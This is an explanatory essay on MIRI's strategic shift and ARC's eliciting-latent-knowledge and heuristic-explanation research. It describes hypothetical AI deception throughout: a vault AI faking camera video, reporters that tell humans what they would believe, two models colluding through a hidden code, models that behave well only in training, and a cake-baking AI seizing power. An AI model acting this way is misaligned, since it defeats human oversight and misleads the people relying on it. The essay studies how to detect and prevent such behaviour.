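In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress on the new directions, although the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had found a fatal flaw.

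Soares wasn't sure why the project had failed. He offered three candidate causes:

- MIRI's researchers had carried it out badly.
- The problem was inherently too hard.
- The underlying theory was wrong.

MIRI stopped the program partly because it was moving slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so a project that moved slowly enough was worth abandoning for one with a real chance of affecting the first very capable systems. This argument holds even if the slow project would eventually succeed, but it requires a better project to move to, and MIRI didn't have one. Its research leaders were still pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from others.

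MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. It had forecast $6.8 million, and most of the overrun came from moving staff and taking precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures cover the whole organization, so they give only a rough upper limit on what the failed program cost that year.

Some staff left, some tried to rescue the program, and others turned to different experiments. MIRI considered supporting several unrelated approaches instead of betting on one. It also considered committing to an entirely new approach, if it found one promising enough, or adapting ideas from the failed program for later work.

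None of these became a new main research program. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its research ambitions in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. Donors gave so much in 2020 and 2021 that MIRI didn't need a fundraiser for several years, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

### From alignment research to a global halt

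MIRI began turning to the public in early 2023, when Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* and gave a TED talk. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced a new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's top priority was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that goal, and research would probably rank below both.

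Bourgon pointed to two changes during 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected, and those people came to think developers might need few or no new ideas to build something catastrophic. The public and policymakers had also reacted to warnings about extinction more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to work.

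One dissenter at MIRI supported a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. This person wanted MIRI to do more experimental work and to develop technical arguments and safety standards that regulators and AI companies could use.

Agent foundations work continued at MIRI after the 2017 program ended, but it stopped not long after this change. The team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding. They decided that a separation made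 more sense, and praised the team's work in the announcement.

MIRI now spends most of its effort trying to stop anyone from building the systems it once hoped to align. MIRI (2024) set its communications team the goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a shutdown to general readers.

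The governance researchers study what a halt would require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures, including light regulation much like today's and a world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which governments build the ability to shut down dangerous AI development and then do so. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications.

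Soares described one way to enforce a halt in an interview for *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he wants the United States and China to treat those chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. Exame presents the book as the point when he gave up on the technical route.

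By mid-2026 MIRI was also running AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its governance team had six new papers due at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and it had argued in the newspaper *The Hill* that the US government should lead a global halt. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research in late 2025.

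### Wrong theory or too little time

MIRI's leaders have mostly blamed a lack of time. In a statement for a US Senate forum, Bourgon wrote that alignment was probably solvable in principle, given a large research effort that might last for generations. If so, almost any theoretical program would now be too slow, which would explain why MIRI lost hope in other people's technical work as well as its own.

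The deadline explains why MIRI gave up when it did, but not why it had so little to show by then. The research may have been moving too slowly or in the wrong direction, and an approaching deadline would be a good reason to stop in either case.

For agent foundations, I would expect most readers of MIRI's own account to conclude that time ran out.

Nobody has refuted its theorems, and the stated reason for the split was the timeframe. But the 2016 advisers had expected this research to be least useful if transformative AI came through deep learning within 20 years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away, and deep learning was by then the obvious route. With another 50 years, somebody might have built a kind of AI that the theory fitted, so the shortage of time and the poor fit with deep learning are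 partly the same problem.

The 2017 program is harder to judge. It had money, engineers and the backing of MIRI's most senior researchers, so its disappointing concrete results are some evidence of a deeper fault. But three years is a short time to replace gradient descent, and Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory when they stopped.

The program could also have failed even with a sound theory and plenty of time, because it depended on AI companies adopting the new foundations. MIRI wasn't trying to match machine learning on speed or cost, and every improvement in ordinary deep learning gave companies less reason to switch to a slower alternative.

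In its public accounts from 2018 and 2020, MIRI didn't describe any of the program's experiments in enough detail for outsiders to assess them. So outsiders can't choose between Soares's three causes, or tell whether reviewers like those of 2016 would have noticed the trouble sooner. Publishing the abandoned work might answer some of these questions, but MIRI's original worry would still apply, because a method that fails to make AI safe could contain ideas that make AI more powerful.

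## ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano assumed that developers would keep training models with gradient descent, which MIRI had tried to replace. At ARC he looked for a method that developers could add to ordinary training with little extra computing power, and that would keep working however capable the model became.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem ARC chose. A model that predicts the world well must represent many facts it never outputs. They called these facts latent knowledge and wanted a way to elicit them, whatever form they take inside the network.

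### A diamond behind cameras

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI's main part is a predictor, a network that takes recent video and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

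Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a safe diamond while a thief takes the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could choose that sequence. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues thought a sophisticated enough sequence could fool all of them. They also didn't want to keep adding sensors forever to guard against the security system itself.

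The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. ARC proposed adding a second output section, the reporter, which would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Because people can't label the hard cases reliably, developers would train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault and any observer can tell what happened, and hope that its answers would stay truthful in the hard cases.

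Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

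| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like those in the top two rows, and both reporters answer those correctly. The owner needs an honest answer in the bottom row, where nobody has a reliable label.

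Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 5 wrong. The human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995, which pushes gradient descent toward the simulator.

### Why ARC chose this subproblem

Christiano and colleagues thought ELK contained much of the difficulty of alignment. They imagined an AI that developers train to bake cakes, using people's ratings as its score. Once it is capable enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks forever. ARC's rough plan for getting the same skills without the coup had four steps:

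1. Search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake cakes as good as that AI's.
2. Solve ELK, so that people can tell what an opaque instruction such as "run this physics simulation" implies about things they care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. Have people use this knowledge to score possible futures, keeping humans safe and leaving the largest choices to future people.
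4. Train a new AI on those scores.

ARC's researchers reached their view of ELK after looking for hard cases in the other steps. They also expected a solution to help with models that behave well only during training. In both problems, developers need a way to get the honest system when a dishonest one scores just as well.

ELK was also narrower than most alignment theory. ARC could work on plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room, without settling what people value, what an agent is or which decision theory is correct. Christiano and colleagues added that optimists about alignment seemed to assume either that ELK would be easy or that weaker AIs would help solve alignment before it became a problem. A solution that worked in the worst case would remove the need to hope for either, and they called this ARC's "plan A".

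The claim that so much depended on ELK was a judgement, since the other steps existed only as sketches and nobody could check that they were easier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also bet on one subproblem within ELK. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The researchers called the simplest version of this "ontology identification", and they couldn't tell whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK.

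Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%. He gave a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem.

### Better labels

If people can't label hard cases, developers could try to get better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and decides that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses points. One that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws answers correctly, but it fails later, when the AI exploits a flaw that depends on physics no human understands.

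AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this strategy even when they assumed that the assistants would be honest. Gradient descent might acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process of discovery that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds that way. With limited resources, people would still understand less than the SmartVault's AI, and the bad reporter could imitate the best-informed person that the developers could produce with those resources.

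ARC also considered searching directly for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, then having them use it to label the data. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict every frame and still not know how to answer the question.

Each improvement changes which human the bad reporter has to imitate, but imitation still works. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved more generally that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper represents the world as a diagram of causes and effects in which developers can observe only some variables. Developers can't reward an answer for matching something they can't observe, so a model that predicts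 how they will evaluate its answers can score as well as an honest one.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ordinary training could still produce honest models most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that choose between models by examining their internals.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC's researchers worked on paper, through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder can try to show that this world is implausible once the breaker fills in the details. If that fails, the builder has to propose a new strategy. The breaker's world can be very unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible.

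The breaker must describe a clear failure, in which the question is about something concrete, the answer is definitely wrong, and the model knew the right answer. For example, a model might correctly predict all the visible consequences of a theft but answer that no theft happened. This rule let the researchers make progress without a formal definition of knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues usually assumed that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which others. Real neural networks are messier, but they doubted that this would make honesty easier to train.

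Since better labels had not been enough, the builder turned to penalties based on how the reporter works. Training would then minimize

*L* + *λ* · *R*

where *L* measures wrong answers on the training questions, *R* is the penalty and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, *L* is the same for both reporters, and training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

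One proposal was to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. That mapping seems simpler, so the penalty should favor the direct translator.

The breaker defeats this by making the predictor larger. The simulator's length stays the same because it depends only on the human model, but the dictionary can keep growing. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy for a translator if the predictor represents solid objects, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million words to describe. The penalty favors a translator that takes 1 million words, but with a large and strange enough predictor the translator might need 11 million, and then the penalty favors the simulator. Training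 a separate reporter for each question doesn't help, because a single dictionary entry can also grow without any obvious limit.

Another proposal used the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor must represent the theft before it can finish predicting the video, so the direct translator can read the diamond's location earlier than the human simulator can read the predicted video. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

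The breaker responds with a scenario in which a careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then goes ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A dishonest reporter can stop as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, so it answers "yes" before an honest reporter could answer. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training data, training can favor the dishonest reporter.

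The researchers still had hope for ELK despite these failures. Penalties on computation seemed to give the direct translator an advantage in some cases, and a cleverly designed dataset might have made that advantage large enough. By the end of the report, they were no longer sure that the problem had any fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

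### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the role of builder and propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* said an entrant could win $5,000 with a strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published, even if ARC could break it with a new one. A strategy that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also wanted the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

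An early round of the ELK contest covered 30 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, all below the $50,000 maximum, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

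Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that developers penalize a reporter if its answers change suddenly when the predictor's activations have barely changed. In one example, a thief repeatedly raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the activations but greatly changes the facts they describe, so an honest reporter's answers would change suddenly too.

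Many other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations, because honest answers should be informative. But a dishonest reporter and the second AI could develop a shared code that hides information in answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

ARC said several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The proposals converged more than ARC had expected. This may mean that ARC had already found most of the obvious ideas, but the convergence is weak evidence of that, because the rules referred entrants to a report full of ARC's own strategies, and they had about two months at most to think of others.

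### Whether to demand a worst-case solution

In ARC's game, a strategy that would work in 99 out of 100 possible worlds loses, just like one that would never work. Some readers of the 2021 report found this strange and wanted to compare strategies by their chances of success. Developers who are about to release a model have to use the best method available, even if someone can imagine a case where it would fail.

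Christiano and colleagues replied that a method could work for human-level AI and break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. Any method that relies on AIs being unable to outsmart people has this weakness, and experiments on today's models might give no warning of it. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, since researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and run one. Even an unsuccessful search would leave developers with strategies to try and specific failures to watch for.

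These are good reasons for some researchers to study the worst case, but even if the game produced a counterexample to every proposed strategy, ARC still wouldn't know how likely any of them was to fail on a real model. ARC acknowledged that its counterexamples might never come up in practice. Estimating the likelihood of failure takes experiments, which other researchers later ran in work such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023).

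### From training strategies to explanations

ARC warned entrants in its prize rules that better data probably wouldn't solve ELK, and that they would need to "open up the black box". The penalties in the 2021 report did this only crudely, by measuring properties such as a reporter's size or how much computation it used.

More basically, the two reporters give their answers for different reasons. When both correctly answer that the diamond is in the room, the direct translator does so because the predictor represents a diamond there, and the human simulator because a person watching the video would think so. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that developers might be able to tell these reasons apart, but expected the attempt to run into old philosophical problems.

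To train against bad reasons, developers would need a precise way to work out why a network produced a particular output, even if no human shares the network's concepts. ARC had no such method, so it began looking for a mathematical account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. Its next major paper was about heuristic arguments, which are reasoned but unproved estimates of what a computation will do. ARC called the paper's open problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

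## ARC's shift to explaining neural networks

Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments to judge what is probably true when nobody has a proof, and ARC hoped to use them to explain neural networks.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) looked for general rules behind these arguments. The presumption in the title is that two things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

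Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how this works. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If *N* and *N* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one *N* in 190. But primes above 2 are odd, so when *N* is prime, *N* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. *N* also isn't a multiple of 3, which makes *N* + 2 more likely to be one and lowers the estimate to about one in 127. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians generally find this kind of argument convincing.

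The same reasoning applies to a circuit. Suppose the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 half the time, and the circuit outputs 1 when "*a* and *b*" and "*a* and *c*" are both true. Each part is true a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both parts use *a*. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the estimate without anyone having to run the circuit.

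ARC conjectured that whenever a computation does something that would be very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason that can be explained in a fairly short argument. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. Neural networks are mathematical objects, so the principle should apply to them too.

ARC expected algorithms, not people, to read the explanations and use them to answer questions. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Most interpretability research, by contrast, tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

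### Two uses for an explanation

ARC first planned to use explanations of neural networks for mechanistic anomaly detection. In ARC's SmartVault example, developers would start with cases they trust and find an explanation of why the camera shows a diamond, which is roughly that a diamond is in front of it. For each new case, they would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the picture. If a thief has faked the video, the camera still shows a diamond but for a different reason, so the method would flag it. This doesn't require anyone to have labelled a theft or even imagined that particular one.

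The method has to distinguish a picture that comes about for a different reason from one that comes about for the usual reason in unusual circumstances. A new light bulb in the vault, for example, also changes how the picture comes about. If the detector raises an alarm for every such change, the owner will soon ignore it.

The other use was low-probability estimation, or estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The failure could still matter after release, when the model handles far more inputs or its users start asking for different things.

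Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. For several precisely defined kinds of random text, they estimated how often a model would choose a particular, very unlikely next word or word fragment. They compared two types of method:

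- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, runs the model on them, and then corrects for having favored those inputs.
- **Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the rare output would occur.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain random sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. This disappointed ARC, because activation extrapolation is closer to what it hoped to develop. Importance sampling also works only if the search can find inputs that bring the model closer to the behaviour, which is a weakness for safety. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a long password, the search may find nothing to guide it towards that password.

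### Competing with random sampling

Until 2025, ARC had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the standard that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same computing time.

Understanding a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic exactly when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and an explanation of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about 3 million.

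That saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden link made all three hold on one input in ten billion, the estimate would be 100 million times too low, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal the link.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a network with weights *θ* that takes a random input *x* and a context *c*, where the context picks out which question to ask about the network. For each network design there should be an estimator *G*, and for each setting of the weights an explanation *π* that isn't much longer than the weights themselves. For every tolerance *ε*, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

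- **Running time.** *G* takes at most about as long as running the network on 1/*ε*² inputs.
- **Error.** Averaged over contexts, its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from averaging 1/*ε*² random samples: E_*c*[(*G* − E_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² · E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*(*c*, *x*))].
- **Method.** *G* is mechanistic, so it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

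With *ε* = 0.01, for example, *G* can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network's output has a variance of 4, the squared error can be at most 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02.

The contexts are there to prevent cheating. If *G* had to answer only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer, but it is too short to contain the answers for every context.

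A circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why ARC thinks the principle is plausible. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Random sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. Perhaps the circuit ignores all but ten of its input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation then only has to state that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can check all 1,024 combinations or, if it has less time, check some and assume the rest split evenly.

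With only enough time to check half the combinations, the estimator would do slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC's principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

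An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same time as the training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

### What counts as mechanistic

Random sampling already meets the principle's conditions on running time and error, so the only new requirement is that the method be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition.

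Michael Winer, giving his own view on ARC's website in 2026, describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In one of his examples, the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of +40. A sampler divides that total by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that scores are evenly split and unrelated to one another, so the checked numbers provide no evidence about the rest. It divides the same total by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000004.

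Both procedures did the same checks and differed only in what they divided by, so it is hard to recognize a mechanistic method from its operations alone. "No random sampling" is a useful rule of thumb, but a mechanistic method may use randomness to decide what to check. The rule also has to cover every part of the network and everything calculated from those parts, or a method could still sample indirectly.

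ARC says its researchers don't need a definition to guide their work because they have strong enough opinions about what counts. That may be true, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle without a definition. Researchers can still test whether a particular method beats sampling on a particular kind of network.

### Results for random networks

ARC's best results are for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Its method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer by summary statistics called cumulants. These include the average and variance of each neuron's output, and measures of how several neurons' outputs vary together.

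A neuron might multiply two inputs by 3 and 4, add the results and replace negative totals with zero. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25. A standard formula then gives an average output of about 2. Later layers are harder because their inputs aren't independent and don't follow exact bell curves. The algorithm handles this by carrying more cumulants forward, which improves accuracy but takes more computation.

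ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarizes a 2026 paper that applied mechanistic estimation to networks with random weights. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error *ε*, the time needed grows like *n*/*ε*² for a network *n* neurons wide, compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

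The method did even better on rare outputs. With about as much arithmetic as *N* random samples require, it could sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100*N*) to within 30%. Sampling is almost useless for outputs this rare, because *N* samples would usually contain no examples of them.

The algorithm works poorly on deep networks, and in practice it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimized the code. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, which worked but was no better than ordinary training.

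The biggest limitation is that all these networks were random. In a trained network, certain complicated patterns that the algorithm discards can become important. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random, and the inductive step is to update an explanation after each step of training. ARC says the inductive step will be much harder.

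ARC's first serious attempt to explain a trained network focused on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights was trained. The idea was to approximate the network by a polynomial and put the coefficients in the explanation. The average output is an infinite sum built from those coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, an estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 on hidden layers that were large but not enormous, but no full solution.

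### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve on these methods. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the neurons' average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. AIcrowd ranks entries by their accuracy on the last layer and gives a bonus for using less computation.

Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. But ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

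| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

The Phase 1 results went against ARC's expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes one contestant's tests, in which a basic mechanistic method had about seven times the error of plain sampling with 5,000 inputs.

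Contestants did improve the mechanistic methods. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a digest that a participant compiled with a language model's help, reports that one team cut the error of a standard cumulant method by 77%. The improved method still had about eight times the error of a method that ran the network on carefully spaced inputs. The same team had more success using a mechanistic estimate partway through the network to correct a sampling estimate.

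ARC's theorem covers wide networks of fixed depth, so these results don't contradict it. ARC had already said that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and Phase 1 used networks four times as deep as the warm-up round. A six-week competition can't show what the best possible algorithm is. But random networks were supposed to be the easy case, and sampling was still ahead on fairly small ones.

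For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. A win for a mechanistic method there would therefore be weaker evidence about networks in general. An entry from late August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes three quarters of its estimate from a mechanistic method and one quarter from sampling, and claims that the mixture beats either one alone. AIcrowd set the deadline for entries at 17 October 2026, and winners are due in November.

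### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its full plan. In 2025 he published his objections, which are mostly about whether anyone could find the right explanations for a trained model.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually does, for reasons that lie in American history. An explanation of the model has to assume such regularities without explaining them. But if it can also assume that "the model behaves nicely when people ask it to", it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi didn't think ARC knew how to decide which regularities an explanation could assume.

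ARC's plan at the time was to define a score for explanations, then let an automated search spend a limited computing budget on whatever mattered most. Matolcsi doubted that a suitable score existed. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that just lists them. A search that rewards such connections might waste its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain why the model deceives people.

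One commenter replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem, because it somehow determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from something deeper. The commenter said a search for explanations could be set up to make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent only needs to produce a model that performs well, while the search would also have to uncover scheming every time, even when this didn't help explain the model's performance, and ignore countless other details that don't affect performance either.

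He also worried about explanations that refer to goals. Most people expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. It would be very hard to explain a world full of people and AIs concisely without referring to goals. But the explanation "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is good at its job" applies equally to an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the video.

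Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, replied that his hopes didn't rest on the specific plan Matolcsi criticized. He thought a formal theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if researchers could convincingly apply it to neural networks, much as a complete human understanding of a network would be. He took several objections seriously, including false alarms in anomaly detection and estimates too noisy to capture very small probabilities.

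Matolcsi responded that ARC would have to deal with unexplainable regularities even to reach this more modest goal. Hilton came to agree that no realistic application to alignment could avoid them, since any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data. He still expected them to be easier to handle once ARC had a working theory of explanations.

In 2026 Christiano described a bolder goal for ARC, which was to explain everything about a purely computational system and accept facts as given only when they come from outside data. A year earlier, ARC might have accepted an explanation of a chess-playing model that assumed a queen is worth nine pawns. Now the explanation should predict how much losing a queen hurts the model's chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than playing out many games would.

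ARC also no longer plans to rank the things that need explaining. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should cover everything the network has learned, and the estimator can work out unimportant details when a question requires them. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. It also makes failure easier to recognize, because ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained behaviour of a purely computational system as a brute fact. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

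### What ARC still can't do

Winer sets out the plan that ARC hopes to follow with a powerful model:

1. Watch the model train, and record new structure as it forms.
2. Turn that structure into an explanation that a mechanistic estimator can use.
3. Estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically on realistic inputs.
4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

ARC wants to observe a model's training because studying the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code in a reasonable time, except what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled that well, ordinary analysis of them would be hopeless.

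But nobody knows how to record structure in general, or exactly what to do with it afterwards. Winer thinks this is because ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks finding good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs. Winer thinks ARC can learn about those by sampling, because nature hasn't been optimized to deceive anyone, whereas training may have optimized a model to deceive. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what behaviour to reward, which would require a mathematically precise score for good outcomes.

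ARC has mostly paused its work on anomaly detection. Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to describe how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic.

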